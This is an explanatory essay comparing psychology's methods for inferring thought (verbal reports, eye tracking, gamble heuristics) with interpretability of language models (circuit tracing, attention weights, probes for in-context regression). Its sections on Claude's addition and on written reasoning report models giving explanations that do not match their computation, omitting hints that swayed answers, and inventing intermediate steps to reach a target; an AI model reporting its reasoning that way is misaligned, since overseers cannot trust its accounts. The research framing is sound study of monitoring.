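*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) pooled 94 comparisons with nearly 3,500 participants. Plain thinking aloud slowed people down but had almost no effect on how well they did, while describing or explaining their thoughts improved their performance. Reports given after the task are less reliable, with substantial forgetting and fabrication.

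A report can be incomplete even if giving it doesn't change performance. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1974 test of completeness by a different Wilson. People learned a concept, wrote down their rule and sorted a set of examples. A week later, they and a group of strangers sorted the examples using the written rule. The learners' new sorting agreed more closely with the strangers' than with their own original sorting, so the learners had probably known more than they wrote down.

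### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models also give fluent explanations of their own reasoning, and researchers can compare these with the models' activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When asked how it got that answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

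The researchers instead found two pathways inside the model. One estimated the size of the sum, at around 92. The other worked out the last digit from a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, because no other number close to 92 ends in 5.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Claude's MLPs using 30 million features. Only about 235 of these are active on an average token, so a researcher can often work out what each one responds to. The replacement model uses these features in place of the MLPs.

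To build an attribution graph for a prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, then discard the minor contributions. For addition, they also plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that tracks the sum produces diagonal stripes, and one that tracks last digits produces a grid.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself, setting groups of features to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the size estimate mostly intact, and Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in that column would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much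 into these digits.

The 98 isn't evidence against carrying, because the schoolbook method would also carry a 1 from 9 + 9 = 18 and give 98. The fact that the size estimate persisted is better evidence, because in the schoolbook method the tens digit depends on the carry. To distinguish the two methods, a test could replace the "6 + 9" features with features for a pair that doesn't carry, such as 1 + 2. The schoolbook method would then give 83, while combining a size estimate near 92 with a final 3 would give 93.

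Lindsey and colleagues did make such a swap in another setting. The "6 + 9" feature was also active when Claude predicted the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 + 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence for the table, because few other explanations would predict a final 8. The swap doesn't test for carrying, since both pairs carry a 1.

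### What the replacement model leaves out

The replacement model only approximates Claude. Its features miss about a fifth of the MLPs' activity by the researchers' measure (a normalised error of 21.7%). To make the replacement match Claude on a given prompt, the researchers add the missing activity back as "error nodes", which they can't interpret. They also copy Claude's attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why.

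The replacement model also responds differently to interventions. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in an original model and its replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

The interventions support the two pathways that the researchers found, but they don't show that Claude adds without carrying, since a carrying step could be in the part the researchers couldn't trace. Other researchers have described language models, including Llama, as adding with clock-like representations of numbers, an account that Ameisen and colleagues regard as broadly compatible with theirs.

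Claude's explanation was probably wrong. Even without the graph, Ericsson and Simon's theory gives reason to discount it, because Claude answered in one word, without writing any intermediate results, and was asked to explain its answer afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, it would probably have described carrying digits, regardless of what its activations were doing.

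### Written reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is closer to thinking aloud. Unlike human speech, this text becomes input for every later token. If Claude first wrote "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", it could then use that carry. But much of the computation happens inside the layers between tokens, and none of it has to appear in the text.

Researchers can test written reasoning much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people. They ask a model a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the answers. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so newer ones may differ. Unlike Nisbett and Wilson's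 shoppers, a model can answer the same question many times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can estimate how often it would have given the hinted answer without the hint.

Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who called a protocol "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". For models, even what the reasoning does contain may be unreliable. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude started from a target answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, add that information about the answer may be present in a model's activations before the reasoning begins. Finding it there with a probe suggests that the reasoning came too late to affect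 the answer, but the model may not be using that information. A more direct test is to change a number in the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match.

Asking a model to write something down may also change its answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce anchoring. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced it on all five test items, but with so few items the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). If the effect is real, it resembles the Tower of Hanoi result, and a developer who makes a model list its influences may be observing a different process from the one the model normally uses.

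### Reports of internal states

Models can also make claims about their own knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to familiar names and suppress its default of saying it can't answer. Changing such features could make the model act as if it knew things it didn't. When the model indicates that it knows an answer, it may be inferring this only from a familiar name.

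A stricter test is to put something into a model's activations and ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the activation pattern for a concept, added it during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms without an injection. A correct report is therefore strong evidence that the concept was present, but failing to report it is very weak evidence of its absence. The result concerns single concepts at artificial strengths, and noticing one is much easier than describing the steps used to add two numbers.

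### Translating activations into text

Researchers are also developing tools that turn a network's activations into ordinary language, typically by giving them to another language model that writes a description. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that such tools are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

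Unlike probing, translating activations into words doesn't require researchers to choose a quantity in advance. But a second system writes the translation, and that system has also learned how people usually explain things. Given activations that encode "36 + 59", it could write that the network carries the 1, whether or not it does, because people usually add that way.

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outside observers suggests a baseline in which researchers give another model only the prompt and ask it to guess what the network is doing. If its guesses are as accurate as the translations of the activations, the activations have added nothing. Researchers can also alter the activations but not the prompt, and check whether the translation changes accordingly. As with a probe, only an intervention on the network can show whether it uses what the translation describes.

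Even a translation that passes all these tests may not identify the algorithm. In the toy system that stores 2x and then adds 2, a translator could describe the stored number as x + 1, which is then doubled, and every intervention on the stored number would produce the output that this description predicts.

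## Eye movements, attention weights and strategy

People rarely plan or remember where their eyes go, so their eye movements are less likely than their spoken reports to reflect their beliefs about how they think. But an eye tracker records only where someone looked, so an experimenter has to assume some link between looking and thinking to infer what the person was computing. Neural network researchers make a similar assumption when they interpret attention weights, which record where a transformer draws information from.

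### The eye-mind assumption

The best-known version of the link comes from research on reading. *Real Reading Behavior*, by Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, describes recording the order and duration of readers' fixations, the brief pauses between eye movements, to build computer models of comprehension. In 1980 Just and Carpenter based their theory of reading on two assumptions. The immediacy assumption is that readers interpret each word as soon as they reach it. Someone reading "The old train the young" settles on a meaning for "train" before seeing the rest, and may have to revise it. The eye-mind assumption is that readers keep looking at a word for as long as they are processing it. If both hold, the time a reader spends looking at a word is how long they take to process it.

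Neither holds exactly. Readers often skip short, predictable words and still understand them, and they pick up some information about the next word before looking at it. They can also still be processing a difficult word after their eyes have moved on. Critics of the 1980 study found that gaze times varied mostly because readers made more fixations on some words, not because each fixation lasted longer. A long word may need extra fixations just to be seen, so it is hard to separate the time spent seeing it from the time spent understanding it. People also sometimes reach the end of a page and realise they were thinking about something else.

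### A rule for choosing between gambles

These problems become more serious when psychologists use gaze to choose between two theories of a decision. Most theories of risky choice have people multiply each possible outcome by its probability, or by some function of it, and add up the results. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006), proposed that people often do no multiplying or adding. For two gambles that each have two possible outcomes and no losses, their rule has three steps:

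1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum. (The tenth is rounded to a number such as 10, 20, 50 or 100.)
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower probability.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

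Suppose gamble A offers a 20% chance of 4,000 and gamble B a 25% chance of 3,000, and each otherwise pays nothing. Both minimum gains are zero, so step 1 doesn't decide the choice. The chances of getting nothing are 80% and 75%, only 5 percentage points apart, so step 2 doesn't decide it either. Step 3 favors A because its maximum gain is higher. When Kahneman and Tversky gave people this problem, 65% chose A.

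Multiplying and adding also picks A, because its expected value is 800 and B's is 750. Cumulative prospect theory, the leading theory that multiplies and adds, picks A too. It first adjusts the amounts and probabilities with curved functions. With the parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, A scores 386 and B scores 334.

When the probabilities rise to 80% and 100%, people's choices rule out plain expected value. Expected value favours the 80% chance of 4,000, which is worth 3,200, but 80% of people took the certain 3,000. The priority heuristic predicts this choice at step 1, because the minimum gains are 0 and 3,000. Cumulative prospect theory predicts it too, scoring the gamble at 898 and the certain 3,000 at 1,148. The two theories therefore predict the same choices on both problems, although they describe very different processes.

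### How well the rule fits choices

Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic on 260 problems from four earlier studies, none of which had been designed to test it. It predicted the majority choice in 87% of them, compared with 77% for cumulative prospect theory and 79% and 69% for two other theories that weigh and add. The heuristic has no adjustable settings, and the other theories used settings estimated from different problems. When the researchers fitted cumulative prospect theory to the 100 randomly generated problems in the collection, it matched 99% of the majority choices, compared with 85% for the heuristic. The theory had an advantage in this comparison because it was fitted to the same choices it had to match, but the result shows that it can be made to match nearly all of them.

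The heuristic does badly when one gamble is much better than the other. Given a 74% chance of 88 or an 86% chance of 19, it picks the second at step 2, because the chances of getting nothing differ by 12 points. Most people sensibly choose the first. Brandstätter and colleagues regard the heuristic as a rule for difficult choices, where the expected values are close.

The selection of problems therefore matters a great deal, and Hilbig, in *One-reason decision making in risky choice* (2008), called it a serious caveat to studies of the heuristic. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* argues more generally that a simple rule can reproduce many choices that seem to require an overall value for each option. The rule finds the feature on which two options differ most and picks the better option on that feature.

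An experimenter can choose problems for which two theories predict different choices. In *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013) gave 40 students 48 such problems to compare the priority heuristic with cumulative prospect theory. The team included all three inventors of the heuristic. When the expected values were close, the heuristic predicted 62% of individual choices and cumulative prospect theory 38%. When one gamble was worth five or six times as much as the other, the heuristic predicted 25% and cumulative prospect theory 75%. The researchers concluded that people switch strategies. But cumulative prospect theory made the same predictions as expected value on all these problems, and when one gamble was worth that much more, a person could also have spotted it without multiplying anything. The choices are evidence against people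 using the priority heuristic on every problem, but they don't show what people did instead.

### What someone using the rule should look at

The two accounts differ more clearly in the order in which people need the information. Someone who weighs and adds should mostly look back and forth between an amount and its probability. Someone following the heuristic should compare the two minimum gains, then their probabilities if necessary, and then the two maximum gains.

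People also have to read the problem before applying either strategy. In *Postscript*, a 2008 reply to their critics, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig assumed that people first read all eight numbers, one gamble at a time. This takes seven moves, four of them between an amount and its probability. Someone weighing and adding then repeats those seven moves. Someone using the heuristic on the 20% and 25% gambles above would need only five more moves, three of them between the same kind of number in different gambles.

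The table shows the resulting predictions for choices that require all three steps. The last column shows what Pachur and colleagues observed in another experiment, in which 40 students opened boxes on a screen to see the numbers. The observed figures don't add up to 100% because the students also made moves that neither strategy predicts, such as from an amount in one gamble to a probability in the other.

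| Move | Priority heuristic | Weighing and adding | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between an amount and its probability | 42% | 57% | 35% |
| Other moves within a gamble | 25% | 29% | 17% |
| Same kind of number, other gamble | 33% | 14% | 26% |

### The process tests

Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, tested the heuristic with the same kind of display, called Mouselab. The program hides each number until the participant moves to its box, so it records every look-up. Of their 28 statistical comparisons, Pachur and colleagues counted 11 that went the way the heuristic predicts, 3 that went the opposite way and 14 that were not significant. Johnson and colleagues gave most weight to the frequent moves between amounts and their probabilities, which they considered a major feature of the data that the heuristic failed to explain. The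 heuristic's defenders agreed that this was the most important test.

Glöckner and Herbold (2011), in *Information Processing in Decisions under Risk*, used an eye tracker, so participants didn't have to open boxes. They gave people 40 choices between gambles with two outcomes each. The choices, decision times and eye movements all conflicted with the heuristic, and people searched mostly within gambles. Cumulative prospect theory predicted the choices well. But the fixations were mostly short, whereas people who deliberately calculate weighted sums tend to make long ones. Glöckner and Herbold concluded that people combine amounts and probabilities by a fast, partly automatic process. Their evidence therefore also counts against the step-by-step arithmetic that many researchers had treated as the alternative to the heuristic.

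Other eye-tracking studies have reached conflicting conclusions. *Attention in risky choice* reports that people looked most at the kind of information that decided their choice and shifted their gaze between the gambles' values for it, which tends to support strategies like the priority heuristic. Stewart, Hermens and Matthews, in *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, found very little systematic variation in eye movements from one choice to another. People made more eye movements when the options were similar and increasingly looked at the gamble they went on to choose. Stewart and colleagues considered these findings inconsistent with prospect theory and the priority heuristic.

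### The defenders' reply

Brandstätter and colleagues argued that their critics had misjudged what the heuristic predicts. The critics had divided the number of moves between amounts and probabilities by the number of comparisons across gambles, and had counted a ratio above 1 as evidence of weighing and adding. But reading the problem already produces many moves between amounts and probabilities. According to a table by Brandstätter and colleagues, someone following the heuristic would have a ratio of 2 after a one-step choice and 1.25 after a three-step choice, compared with 4 for someone weighing and adding. A ratio of 1.5 would therefore be closer to what the heuristic predicts, even though it is above 1.

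This is a good reply, but it depends on the assumed length of the reading phase. Brandstätter and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from Mouselab data when reading ends and choosing begins. If critics assumed a shorter reading phase, the same moves would count against the heuristic.

When Pachur and colleagues compared the two accounts directly, the heuristic predicted the order of search somewhat better, with an average error of 5.4 against 6.2 for weighing and adding. Random search would have given an error of 6.8, so neither account improved on it by much. The heuristic was worse at predicting how often people opened each box (12.5 against 9.8). But weighing and adding and random search both predict that people open all the boxes equally often, so the better fit of weighing and adding here is weak evidence that anyone was calculating.

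The frequency of look-ups was also a poor guide to what mattered in a decision. People looked most often at the maximum gains, but the four rules Pachur and colleagues tried that put the maximum first predicted choices no better than chance. People looked at the maximum gains more often when these differed a lot between the gambles. One explanation is that similar numbers are easier to remember ("both about 800" is easier than "800 and 1,200"), so people look again because they 've forgotten a number, not because they give it more weight.

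The display may also have encouraged people to search within a gamble. Johnson and colleagues separated the gambles with a line, and Glöckner and Herbold grouped each amount with its probability. Pachur and colleagues did neither and found much less such search, though they didn't vary the layout to test this explanation. The recording method also seems to matter. The defenders note that spoken reports have given the most evidence for comparisons across gambles and Mouselab the least, with eye tracking in between.

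### Attention weights

A transformer's attention weights look like a much better version of gaze data. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and, in most language models, the ones before it. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The head multiplies each token's value, a list of numbers computed from its residual stream, by that token's weight, and adds up the results:

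output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

An attention head's design links "looking" to processing. The head reads tokens only through its attention weights, so a token with zero weight adds nothing to its output. A person, by contrast, can still think about a number after looking away.

The weights still don't show what information the head takes. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 2 and 4. A head that puts all its weight on the middle token outputs 2, and so does a head that splits its weight equally between the other two. A large weight may also multiply a very small value. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues found that heads in the language model BERT often gave large weights to punctuation-like separator tokens whose values were so small that they contributed little. And after the first layer, a token's stream includes information from other tokens, so a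 head that attends to "bank" may be collecting information that an earlier head copied there from "river".

### Is attention an explanation?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a network's predictions. Their networks processed a text one word at a time with a recurrent layer, then combined the words into a prediction with a single attention layer. If the weights showed which words mattered, they should have agreed with other measures of importance, such as how much the prediction changes when a word is removed, but the agreement was usually weak. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In a negative film review, for example, they could move the attention away from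 the word "waste" and still get the same rating.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged. No trained network had produced those weights, so the weights didn't show that a network could work that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to give the same predictions as the originals with different attention. They succeeded to some extent, but the attention weights couldn't differ from the originals as freely as the text-by-text method had suggested.

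They also checked whether the tasks needed attention. On some of them, a network with equal weights on every word did about as well as one that learned its weights, so shuffling the weights on those tasks couldn't show much. In another test, they gave the original networks' weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. It generally did better with these weights than with equal ones, which suggests that the weights carried information about which words were useful.

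The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that different attention weights can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights can still be informative, and argued that attention may provide one explanation, even if it isn't the only one. For someone trying to identify an algorithm, the larger problem is that the explanation isn't unique. These experiments didn't settle whether ordinary training would produce very different attention patterns for the same task.

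### Matching brackets

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) answered that question for a small task in *Transformers are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*. They trained transformers on strings of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the last opening bracket still open. After "( [ ] {", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is "}". A programmer would normally solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the end of a list and removing it when it is closed. A transformer could do something similar by putting all its attention on the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had found attention patterns that looked like this.

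A transformer can also solve the task while attending equally to every token. If the first layer computes each bracket's type and depth, the second can give an opening bracket a positive value and its closing partner the negative of that value, so that matched pairs cancel.

| Bracket | Value | Weight, looking up the last open bracket | Weight, cancelling pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | + round, depth 1 | 0 | ¼ |
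| [ | + square, depth 2 | 0 | ¼ |
| ] | − square, depth 2 | 0 | ¼ |
| { | + curly, depth 2 | 1 | ¼ |

Looking up the last open bracket gives "curly, depth 2". Cancelling pairs leaves "round, depth 1" and "curly, depth 2", each with a weight of one quarter, and a later step only has to pick the deeper one. Both methods predict "}", although the first concentrates attention on a single bracket and the second spreads it evenly.

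Many other attention patterns also work. Inserting a matched pair such as "[ ]" into a string never changes which bracket has to close next. Wen and colleagues proved that, in the two-layer transformers they analysed, this requires the two brackets' contributions to balance. Each contribution is an attention weight multiplied by a value, so training can reach the right balance with many different weights. They also showed that a network can solve the task even when one layer's attention pattern is nearly random.

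In their experiments, ordinary training produced this variety. Transformers that reached at least 97% accuracy had very different attention patterns, which typically didn't match the pattern expected of a stack. The experiments used small networks and an artificial language, so they don't establish how much attention varies in large language models. But they do show that a network can perform well without attending the way a programmer would expect.

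An intervention could separate the two methods in the table. If an experimenter stops the head from reading "]", looking up the last open bracket still gives "}", because that method gave "]" no weight. Cancelling pairs would leave both a square and a curly bracket at depth 2, so the network should split its prediction between "]" and "}". The result depends on what the head does with the bracket, which the attention weights alone don't show.

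### Recent work on attention

Large language models give further reason for caution, because many of their heads put most of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is. Barbero and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this lets a head do almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add, and prevents information from different tokens from mixing too much. If so, the token with the largest weight in such a head contributes the least to the head's output.

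Researchers increasingly use attention patterns to decide where to intervene. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning and found heads through which many later sentences attended to the same few earlier ones. They blocked attention to individual sentences and measured how the rest of the text changed. Separately, they replaced a sentence and let the model continue from there. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to matter most. Unlike a count of attention weights, these interventions provide evidence that the text depends on those sentences.

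Another approach is to explain why a head attends where it does, which Anthropic's circuit tracing of Claude's addition had not done. A head computes each attention weight from a score, which depends on how well the current token matches a token the head could attend to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits this score into contributions from pairs of features, one from each token. When Claude answers a multiple-choice question, for instance, a head may attend to option B because a feature that marks B as correct matches a feature for giving an answer. A head that tended to attend to the second option whether or not it was correct could produce the same attention pattern on that question, but its score would come from features for position.

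## Regression inside a transformer

Language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given a few English words with their French translations, a model will usually translate the next word, although its weights don't change. Researchers want to know what procedure the model carries out on the examples. Fitting a linear rule is much easier to study than translation, because statisticians know several algorithms for it and can write down every intermediate result, while nobody can list the possible procedures for translation.

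Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022). Each training sequence contained up to 40 pairs of x and y that followed the rule y = w·x. The input x is a list of d numbers, the weight vector w is a list of d coefficients, and y is the sum of each input number multiplied by its coefficient. The network had to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. The researchers drew a new w for every sequence so that the network couldn't memorise it. Their best network had 16 layers and represented each token with 512 numbers at each layer.

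### Proofs and predictions

Akyürek and colleagues first proved that a transformer can run two standard algorithms. They showed that a single layer can copy, multiply or divide numbers, then constructed weights by hand that chain these operations. One set of weights performs a step of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts w to reduce the error. Another performs one update of ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large coefficients. More layers allow more steps. These proofs show what a transformer could do, but training might produce something else.

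The researchers then compared a trained network's predictions with those of textbook methods, on problems with eight inputs. The squared difference between the network's predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Nearest neighbours, which averages the y values of the most similar inputs, matched the network much less closely. With fewer than eight examples, many different w fit the data perfectly. Least squares then gives the w whose entries have the smallest sum of squares, and the network's predictions matched those from that w. When the researchers added noise to y, the predictions matched ridge regression with the best penalty for that amount of noise.

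We can learn little from this match about the steps the network takes. These are the best possible predictions for data generated this way, so any network trained close to the minimum error will make them. Gradient descent that starts from w = 0 also ends at the smallest w that fits, because each step only adds multiples of the inputs. Shallow networks can't reach the best predictions. Those with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close, and those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression. Networks with eight or more layers were closest to least squares.

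### What the probes found

To study the steps, Akyürek and colleagues probed a network trained on problems with four inputs. They looked for the least-squares w and for the moment vector X′y, which is the sum of every input multiplied by its y:

X′y = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ.

They trained a separate probe for each layer and each number of examples. Each probe took a weighted average of the activations across tokens and passed it through either a linear layer or a small network. Training also set the weights in that average, so they indicate which tokens the probe used to recover the quantity.

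X′y became readable around layer 7 and w around layer 12, and neither was readable at the input. The small-network probes did better than the linear ones, so the network stores both quantities in a more complicated form than the hand-built constructions do. The probes mostly read from the token for the latest y, or from all the y tokens after the fourth once there were more than four examples.

An algorithm that computes X′y and then uses it to find w would produce this order. Akyürek and colleagues presented the result only as preliminary evidence that the network shares features with standard algorithms. The result doesn't identify the algorithm, as the formulas show.

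### Three algorithms that use the same moment vector

Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per example, and let S = X′X. Gradient descent starts from w₀ = 0 and repeatedly moves w in the direction that reduces the error fastest, with a step size η:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + η(X′y − Swₖ), so w₁ = ηX′y.

The closed-form solution inverts S:

w = S⁻¹X′y.

Newton's method, in the version that matters here, improves an estimate M of that inverse:

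Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, with wₖ = MₖX′y.

All three algorithms multiply X′y by something to get w. When each input is a single number, S and X′y are single numbers too. For the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), S is 1 + 4 = 5 and X′y is 3 + 12 = 15. The closed form gives 15/5 = 3. The first step of gradient descent with η = 0.1 gives 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, and Newton's method multiplies 15 by successively better estimates of 1/5. All three predict that a probe will find 15 in an early layer and 3 in a late one, so this result gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between any two of them. It does count against nearest neighbours, which doesn't use X′y.

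### Whether the probe did the work

A probe might also compute X′y itself, even if the transformer doesn't. Forty examples, each with four inputs and one output, contain only 200 numbers, which would fit in a 512-dimensional residual stream. If the transformer copied the examples into one token's stream, a probe that is a small neural network might learn to multiply the inputs by the outputs and add the products.

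Control tasks, which check whether a probe can also learn random labels, come from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a simple example: a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is a verb without using anything the network encodes about grammar. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabels the text accordingly. Then

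selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Low selectivity means the probe may have memorised its answers. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found linear probes more selective than small networks of similar accuracy. Akyürek and colleagues got their best results from small networks.

For numerical targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the correct values among the inputs and measures how much lower the probe's error is on the unshuffled values. This control would detect a probe that memorised X′y but not one that calculated it, because no calculation can recover shuffled values. A better control would be a quantity that requires the same arithmetic but that none of the algorithms needs, such as the sum of each y multiplied by the previous x. If the probe recovered this quantity as accurately as X′y, it would probably be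 doing the arithmetic itself.

As a different control, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on sequences in which every coefficient was 1, then probed it on sequences with random coefficients. The probes did much worse than on the main network. This rules out the possibility that a probe can get X′y from any transformer given the same data. But the control network can predict y by adding up the current inputs, so it doesn't need to keep earlier examples. The difference could therefore mean that the main network computes X′y, or only that it keeps the examples from which a probe can compute it.

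Control tasks have their own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. Its probe scored 74% on random parts of speech, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, although another test had suggested that the probe learned little by itself.

Some recent controls test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning make a patch succeed. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes beat the control. Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as evidence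 that a network genuinely encodes a property. This evidence supports only the weakest of the four claims, that the quantity is decodable.

### One layer as one step

The strongest case for gradient descent compares the network's weights with a construction. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, simplified attention by removing the softmax, the function that makes attention weights positive and makes them add up to 1. A head can then weight each earlier y by how well its input matches the new input x:

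prediction = (η/n)(y₁(x₁·x) + … + yₙ(xₙ·x)).

This equals (η/n)(X′y)·x, the prediction after one step of gradient descent from zero when the error is averaged over n examples. The researchers trained a one-layer network on problems with ten inputs and ten examples. Its weights matched the hand-built ones, apart from rescalings that don't affect the output. Blending the two sets of weights gave the same error, and the agreement held for inputs on a different scale from those in training.

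This is much better evidence than a probe result, because it covers the whole computation. It also shows that a probe could miss X′y in a network that does take gradient steps. The head multiplies each y by a single number and adds up the results, so the vector X′y never has to appear in any token's stream.

The result is less informative about deeper networks. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of this simplified attention can't do better than one gradient step, so successful training could hardly have produced anything else. One layer also can't distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method, because if Newton's method starts with M₀ = η, its starting estimate is ηX′y, the same as the first gradient step.

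Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks with more layers beat plain gradient descent. Each layer also transformed the inputs in a way that corrects for curvature (the error is steeper in some directions than in others). *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) studies a related variant that rescales the steps. "Gradient descent" therefore covers several algorithms in this literature, some much faster than the plain version.

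### Error by layer

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, tested the algorithms by how fast the error falls. With the two pairs above, η = 0.1 and M₀ = 0.1, the estimates of w are:

| Steps | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.8125 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 2.988 |
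| 4 | 2.8125 | 2.99995 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step. Newton's method squares the remaining fraction of the error, taking it from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. Every estimate in the Newton column also occurs in gradient descent, after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Finding the estimate 2.8125 inside a network therefore wouldn't distinguish the methods, but how the estimate changes from one layer to the next could.

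Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with ordinary attention on problems with 20 inputs. They froze it and retrained its final linear read-out separately for each layer, to see how well that layer's activations predicted y. For each layer, they then found how many steps of Newton's method and of gradient descent gave errors most similar to the layer's own. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer matched about three more Newton iterations than the layer before. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

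The rate was far more informative than overall similarity. The network's similarity score was 0.991 for Newton's method and 0.957 for gradient descent, where 1 means that the errors are proportional. Both scores are high because the two methods end at the same answer.

The difference in speed is larger on harder problems. Gradient descent has to keep its steps small enough not to overshoot in the steepest direction. If the error is 100 times as steep in one direction as in another, each step removes only about 1% of the error in the flatter one. After 1,024 steps, about 0.003% remains. Newton's method can get there in ten iterations, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. When Fu and colleagues generated inputs with this imbalance, gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as on balanced inputs. If it used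 plain gradient descent, each of its 12 layers would have to take about 170 steps to do this.

This is good evidence against plain gradient descent with a few steps per layer. The gradual improvement is also evidence against the network inverting S in a single layer, which would have caused a sudden drop in error. But the evidence doesn't single out Newton's method, because BFGS, another fast method that uses curvature, matched the layers similarly. Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some method of this kind. They also note a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and match its speed, so their disagreement with von Oswald and colleagues is partly about what counts as gradient descent.

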